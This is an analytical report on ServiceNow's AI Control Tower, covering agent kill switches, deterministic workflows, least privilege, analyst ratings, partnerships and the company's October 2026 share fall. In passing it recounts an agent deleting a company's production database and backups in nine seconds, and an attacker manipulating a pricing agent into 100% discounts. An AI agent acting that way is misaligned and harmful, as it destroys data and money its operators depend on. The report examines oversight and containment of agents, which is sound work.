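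ServiceNow can shut off an agent on another company's platform only if that platform accepts a command to do so. In May, Techzine could not establish whether the big cloud providers offered such a command. ServiceNow's later connection to Azure AI Foundry shows that this platform does. Chief executive Bill McDermott described the kill switch more broadly in May, as a way to pause, redirect or stop any agent anywhere in the enterprise. In July, TechRadar quoted him in the headline of Moore (2026), *We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue*.

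Where no such command exists, ServiceNow can try to use Veza to take away the agent's permissions. Techzine thought this could work on the big clouds but would be much harder inside business applications. It also did not expect their suppliers to offer a kill switch soon. An HR agent that Workday runs on its own data may never need a permission that ServiceNow can revoke. The customer would then have to turn the agent off in Workday, if Workday allows that.

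### McDermott's case for deterministic control

McDermott told the May conference about an agent that had deleted a company's entire production database and every backup in nine seconds. Lichtenberg reports that McDermott and Zavery argued from such cases that businesses need deterministic execution, in which the same input always produces the same result. Language models are probabilistic, so the same question can get a different answer tomorrow. "It has to be deterministic, and it has to be right every time," McDermott said. In their view, a model may recommend a change to the payroll, but a fixed workflow should carry it out, and the company must be able to trace and stop every step.

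Models can give different results for the same input, which makes them harder to test and audit. A deterministic system is consistent, but it can still be wrong. For example, a rule that allows refunds below $25 will allow them even when the customer is lying. If the agent accepts any claim about a broken mug and a thousand people take advantage of this, a company could lose $24,000 in refunds of $24 each, all of which the rule allows.

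The company can reduce the loss with more rules, such as requiring an order number, allowing one refund per order and setting a daily total. But it can't use such rules to determine whether the mug was really broken, and a company that could settle every case by rule would have little need for an agent. Fixed limits are worth putting outside the model because they cap the losses from an agent's mistakes, but the agent can still make wrong decisions within those limits.

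The demand that a company be able to stop every action is hard to meet with a shutdown, which normally comes after the action that triggered it. In McDermott's example, nobody could have read an alert and pressed a button within nine seconds. An automatic shutdown might have saved part of the data, but it couldn't have brought back what was already gone. The example supports least privilege more than a kill switch, because the backups would have survived without anybody detecting anything if the agent had never had permission to delete them.

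ServiceNow's executives differ in emphasis on how much people should oversee agents. Paul Fipps, who runs its customer operations, said that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). Casey wants people to approve high-risk actions. The two views are compatible if people handle the slow, high-stakes decisions and leave the fast, clear-cut ones to the software. In the pricing demonstration an administrator approved the shutdown, which Techzine took to mean that customers can choose how much the software does alone. The choice is difficult because an automatic shutdown also reacts to false alarms. An attacker who learned what triggers it could use it to switch off a competitor's order system.

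### What a shutdown interrupts

In September 2026, Bhakti Pitre, ServiceNow's vice president for AI platform security products, gave the company's fullest reply to concerns about shutdowns. Anthony (2026) reports the argument in *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*. Pitre said that shutting off an agent is easy, but that a company needs to know why it is doing so and which business processes depend on the agent. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. But if an agent is allowed to offer 10% discounts and an attacker has got it to offer 100%, the company should shut it off.

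The distinction is sensible, but the discount example also shows how much depends on the earlier limits. If the pricing system refused any discount above 10%, the attack would fail and the agent could probably keep serving other customers while someone investigated. A company needs the emergency shutdown mainly for harms it did not foresee, or foresaw but did not block.

Weighing the business context takes time, during which an agent that is giving away stock keeps losing the company money. ServiceNow addresses this with the map of services and people in the CMDB, which a company can prepare in advance. Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and on the last day of the month it starts sending money to an unfamiliar account. Stopping it protects the money but leaves other suppliers unpaid. A company that had planned for this might pause the agent, send its waiting payments to the finance team and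 call the person named in the CMDB record, though this plan fails if the record is out of date.

Pitre also conceded that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches, from the employee's computer to the network and the gateway. ServiceNow is working with Okta, an identity company, to secure the session tokens and identities that agents use. This should make pausing and deactivating more reliable for agents that log in through Okta. It won't help with an agent that a developer started on a private account with a personal key, since somebody has to find the developer to stop it.

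## How analysts, customers and investors have received it

Most of the praise for AI Control Tower comes from people who have watched ServiceNow demonstrate it. Favourable quotations in ServiceNow press releases are weak evidence because the company chooses whom to quote. Independent analysts are freer to criticise, though many also sell advice to software companies. Comparative ratings are better evidence because they apply the same criteria to every product. Measured results from customers would be the strongest evidence, but nobody seems to have published any for this product.

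### Gartner's forecast for 2028

ServiceNow has promoted the product with a forecast from Gartner, a research company that advises technology buyers. ServiceNow's *The view from an AI control tower* quotes Gartner's prediction that by 2028, companies using AI governance platforms will have customer trust ratings 30% higher and regulatory compliance scores 25% better than their competitors'. Gartner uses the term "AI governance platforms" for all software that registers AI and applies policies to it.

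The forecast is therefore not evidence of whether AI Control Tower works, or works better than a rival. Even if the numbers turn out to be right, the software may not be the cause, because a company willing to pay for AI governance was probably more careful than its competitors to begin with.

### What independent analysts think

*Agentic AI And IT Maturity* (Leggett and Betz, 2025) collects reactions to the 2025 launch from analysts at the research company Forrester. Betz counted AI Control Tower among ServiceNow's "very sensible bets", but said nobody knew how they would turn out. Rowan Curran, another analyst, found ServiceNow's plans for agents cohesive but thought they were still a vision of the future for most customers. Curran added that no supplier of agents had yet settled the main questions about testing and security.

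Forrester was more worried about the customers, because ServiceNow's plans depend on trusted data and systems that work well together, and many IT departments have neither. It also warned that business staff who get tired of a slow, know-it-all IT department buy their own technology. If that department runs AI Control Tower, those staff could avoid its approvals too. ServiceNow has since added many of the functions that were missing in 2025, but product updates can't fix a customer's data or its IT department's reputation.

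Reactions to the 2026 expansion were more varied. Constellation Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* (2026) said the tracking of costs and returns might be one of the most useful additions. NAND Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* (2026) was the most enthusiastic, and advised companies to make AI Control Tower a priority whatever they decide about the rest of ServiceNow's platform. Its main reasons were that ServiceNow has spent 22 years encoding approval chains, escalation rules and compliance procedures, which a new competitor can't copy quickly, and that the product covers many suppliers' AI, while the tools from Salesforce and Microsoft concentrate on their own. NAND doesn't describe any test of these functions, and it discloses that it does paid work for technology companies, possibly including those it discusses.

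Josh Bersin, an analyst of HR technology, was more doubtful in *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything*. Bersin argues that a shortage of AI uses that pay for themselves is a bigger problem for most companies than AI chaos, and that they should redesign their work before buying layers of security. Bersin often talks to ServiceNow customers who have licensed software they don't yet use. The criticism is more credible because Bersin's HR assistant, Galileo, is an add-on to ServiceNow's employee assistant.

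Bersin is probably right about a company with three agents. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *$96 billion giant ServiceNow doesn’t see a ‘SaaSpocalypse.’*, reports a case where a lack of governance blocked the return on AI agents. Paul Fipps of ServiceNow described a technology chief in India who had built 30 agents for a bank and couldn't put any of them to work, because nobody could establish what the agents had access to. The story is second-hand and Fipps's company sells a product to fix this problem, but it is plausible for a regulated bank.

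Techzine took a position between these views in May. It said ServiceNow was probably ahead of other suppliers but could not fully demonstrate its promise to govern any AI on any cloud. It also said ServiceNow should state which platforms it can control agents on and which it can only see them on.

### Comparative ratings

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms in June 2026. In these charts, Gartner rates suppliers on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision, and calls those that do well on both "Leaders". According to OneTrust (2026), a competitor of ServiceNow, IBM ranked highest on both measures, and ServiceNow and Truyo were also among the Leaders.

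A companion report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), scores 13 products on 13 criteria, including AI discovery, policy enforcement, evidence collection, ease of implementation and value tracking. Gartner also rates each product for four uses: risk and compliance, security, day-to-day governance, and governance of agents.

Gartner sells the scores to its clients, but some suppliers advertise their best ones. Holistic AI (2026) reports that it received the top scores for risk and compliance (3.90 out of 5) and for discovering and registering AI. ServiceNow therefore didn't come first in discovery, the function its product started with. It may have been a close second, since a rival has no reason to advertise a small gap.

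IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* (2026) shows the same 13 suppliers on the chart, which do not include Microsoft, Salesforce or Workday. ServiceNow's place as a Leader therefore comes mostly from a comparison with IBM, SAP and a group of specialists, and it does not help a buyer choose between ServiceNow and Microsoft.

Gartner has also published warnings. In September 2025, its *Key Considerations for Adopting the ServiceNow AI Platform* (Laske, Miljanovski and Cook, 2025) told heads of IT operations to assess the platform's cost, security and governance implications carefully. On 1 June 2026, Gartner published a note called *ServiceNow AI Control Tower Will Not End Agentic AI Sprawl* (sprawl is the uncontrolled spread of agents through a company). Gartner retracted the note the next day for additional reviews and republished it on 15 June after a further review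 by ServiceNow, according to its *Corrections 2026* (2026).

Gartner treats notes about other suppliers in a similar way, so that sequence is less suspicious than it looks. In March it put a note on governing Anthropic's Claude Code through an external review and republished it unchanged. The ServiceNow note also kept its blunt title. The note does not contradict the rating two weeks later, since a product can be one of the best in its category without solving the problem.

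Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* (2026) claims that Monitaur received the only "Customer Favorite" label in Forrester's comparison of AI governance products, which would mean that ServiceNow did not get one.

### Should one supplier govern everyone's AI?

Nearly every large business software company wants to be the one that controls its customers' agents, according to Runtime's *ServiceNow's new bid to control enterprise AI* (2026). ServiceNow argues that it has the context to do this. Its president, Amit Zavery, told Lichtenberg that the company's data on how businesses work, from 7 trillion transactions a year, exists only on its platform.

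If an agent changed the bank details of 400 suppliers overnight, a standalone monitoring tool could raise an alarm about the number. ServiceNow might also have the record of a manager approving the change on Tuesday and a list of the payments due that morning, which somebody could use to decide whether to stop the agent. The argument is a good one for companies that already run their approvals on ServiceNow, but those that keep their approvals in another vendor's software would benefit much less.

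One objection is that customers become dependent on ServiceNow, because their policies, approvals and audit evidence accumulate in the product and make it harder to leave each year. Bersin quotes a journalist who called the strategy a "tollgate for agents". Frontier advises buyers to find out how easily they could replace a component without losing their policies. The best time to ask is before signing, while ServiceNow is still trying to win the contract.

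ServiceNow in turn depends on its rivals for access to their platforms. Techzine points out that suppliers of business applications want to sell their own licences and agents, so they probably won't open their platforms fully to a competitor. Workday, for example, sells its own agent register. Bersin could not work out how ServiceNow would enforce the business rules inside Workday or SAP.

ServiceNow also has a conflict of interest, because it sells agents for IT, HR, finance and customer service and would be judging them alongside other companies' agents. The comparison could be unfair even without deliberate bias, because the records of ServiceNow's own agents will usually be more complete, and a well-documented agent looks safer than one with little data on the dashboard.

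In Gartner's *First Take*, Davies, O'Farrell and Litan (2026) wrote that companies must not rely solely on Google's built-in controls for agents, and should add third-party tools and manual processes. This is an argument for using ServiceNow to supervise Google's agents, but by the same reasoning a company should have something other than ServiceNow to supervise ServiceNow's own agents.

Some suppliers doubt that a separate control layer is the right design. *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (Dunlap, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether to use such a layer or orchestration frameworks, the software that coordinates agents as they work. A company can start a single inventory before the dispute is settled, since one is useful whoever supplies it. It is riskier to let the same supplier keep the inventory, judge the agents and hold the only copy of the evidence.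 Keeping a second copy of the activity logs elsewhere would be a fairly cheap precaution.

### The Microsoft integration and the Control Tower Alliance

Microsoft is a test of whether rivals will share their data, because its product for monitoring and managing agents, Agent 365, competes directly with AI Control Tower. In May 2026, Microsoft and ServiceNow agreed to connect the two products. According to Constellation Research, AI Control Tower will cover agents in Agent 365 and agents built with Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio.

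Microsoft benefits in return because ServiceNow will offer its own agents through the Agent 365 marketplace. NAND Research adds that these agents will work inside Outlook, Word and PowerPoint, and that both platforms will meter their use. But Microsoft is also a rival. It decides how much data to pass on, and it could share less if AI Control Tower started to take customers from Agent 365. Some customers may also pay for two registers of the same agents.

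ServiceNow announced the Control Tower Alliance on 28 October 2026. The 11 companies that founded it with ServiceNow are the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI security companies Zenity, WitnessAI and HiddenLayer, and Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Stripe, Okta, Cisco and Kong. ServiceNow plans to certify the members' products, integrate them with its own and sell them jointly. Kong (2026), which makes software that manages traffic between programs, announced its membership the same day.

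Certification would show that a partner's product passed ServiceNow's tests for working with its software, which is useful because connectors do fail. But Frontier notes that neither ServiceNow nor Kong has disclosed how thorough the tests are or whether they match what a customer needs. It adds that the announcement doesn't establish that every partner's product has completed them. ServiceNow will also earn money from selling the products it certifies, which gives it a reason to pass them.

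Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, SAP, Oracle and Workday are not founding members of the alliance. Most of the companies that joined supply models, computing, identity or security, and they gain sales if their products work with ServiceNow's. Suppliers of business applications have more to lose, and ServiceNow has the most trouble seeing and stopping agents on their platforms. The alliance does little to solve that problem unless some of them join.

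### Tracking costs and returns

Arcilla (2026) describes these functions in *ServiceNow AI Control Tower*, written for the research company Omdia. For each AI project, the product compares planned, budgeted and actual costs. A separate page shows measures of value, such as hours saved, daily users and actions the AI has completed, and customers can add their own. The May 2026 expansion added tracking of tokens, the units of text suppliers use to price AI models. Frontier describes a plan for Stripe to contribute spending controls from its billing product Metronome through the alliance.

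Returns are harder to measure than costs, because suppliers bill for costs but returns depend on assumptions. Suppose an agent answers 10,000 staff questions a month and the company assumes each answer saves six minutes. The dashboard would show 1,000 hours saved. If most people could have found the answer themselves in two minutes, the true figure is closer to 333 hours, and lower still if they check the agent's answer. Counting the agent's actions is a worse measure, because an agent that takes five steps to do a one-step job scores higher than one that does it in a single step.

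ServiceNow uses AI Control Tower on its own AI. According to Techzine, the company monitors 1,600 AI assets with it and puts their cumulative value at half a billion dollars. This is ServiceNow's own estimate, made with a tool it sells. To test the estimate, ServiceNow would have to compare teams that use the AI with similar teams that don't.

### Price and packaging

ServiceNow does not publish a price for AI Control Tower. In November 2025, the product's page on Gartner's customer review site, *Servicenow AI Control Tower*, described a subscription that varied with the modules, the volume of use and the number of users. ServiceNow has since changed how it packages the product. NAND Research reports that every product tier now includes all of AI Control Tower's functions, and argues that this removes the cost barrier.

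"Removes" is too strong. Managed assets still count towards the licence, so the cost can rise with the number of agents a company governs, and somebody has to set up the connectors and do the assessments. ServiceNow has also offered a free year with a stated value of $2 million, which a buyer can't check without a public price. The second-year price matters more, because by then the company's records and approvals will be in the product.

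### What customers report

Most of the measured customer results are for other ServiceNow products. According to Lichtenberg, a Standard Chartered executive told the May conference that an AI assistant for 85,000 employees had raised the share of cases resolved without human staff from 77% to 90%. Hitachi Energy reported 25% fewer calls to its IT service desk after introducing AI for 70,000 employees. Neither result is evidence that AI Control Tower works well. Fortune, which published Lichtenberg's article, discloses that ServiceNow is a partner and provided research materials for it.

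In June 2026, Gartner's review site had one customer review of AI Control Tower, a five-star rating from a director at a large IT services company. The reviewer said the team had managed each use of AI separately and found it hard to know what was running, and that the product brought this into one view. The reviewer found the setup "quite involved" at the beginning. The review includes no figures, such as how many unknown agents the company found. Rivals also had few reviews, with 11 for Microsoft Purview and seven for OneTrust.

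Arcilla concludes that AI Control Tower can raise the chances that an AI project succeeds. Omdia based this view on guided demonstrations, including one of a proposed credit-scoring system in which the software created the review tasks and listed the risks. Demonstrations can show that these functions exist, but finding out whether projects succeed more often would require following real ones.

### The October 2026 results

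On 28 October 2026 ServiceNow raised its 2026 target for net new annual contract value from AI to $1.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Annual contract value is what customers have agreed to pay per year, and "net new" means the amount added minus the amount lost. The target covers all of ServiceNow's AI products, so it doesn't show how much AI Control Tower earns. ServiceNow itself may find that hard to calculate, because every tier now includes the product.

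The shares fell 26.5% the next day, to $110.30. A 22% loss earlier that day was already the largest intraday fall since 2016, according to 每日经济新闻's *SERVICENOW股价大跌22%，创2016年以来最大盘中跌幅* (2026). Revenue had slightly beaten expectations, but 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports that investors worried about a forecast that growth in contracted revenue due within a year would slow from 20.5% in the third quarter to 18.5% in the fourth. Moadel's *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (2026) also gives the slower growth more weight than the raised AI target.

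Profit also disappointed. Net income fell about 45% to $277 million, and adjusted earnings were $1.00 a share, below the $1.02 analysts had expected. 钛媒体 attributes this to lower interest income and the debt from buying Armis, a security company. ServiceNow bought Armis and Veza as part of the same push into security, so investors are already paying for some of the technology around AI Control Tower but cannot see how much revenue the product brings in.

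Part of the fall may have had little to do with ServiceNow. Google fell more than 12% on the same day and the security company Fortinet fell almost 21%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). Investors had also long been nervous about business software. Runtime reported in May that ServiceNow's shares had fallen 53% in a year on fears that companies would use AI to build their own applications.

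By 17 November the shares had fallen 38% since the results, a loss of about $59 billion, according to *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026). Those figures imply the company was then worth roughly $96 billion, about the same as when it presented the expanded AI Control Tower in May.
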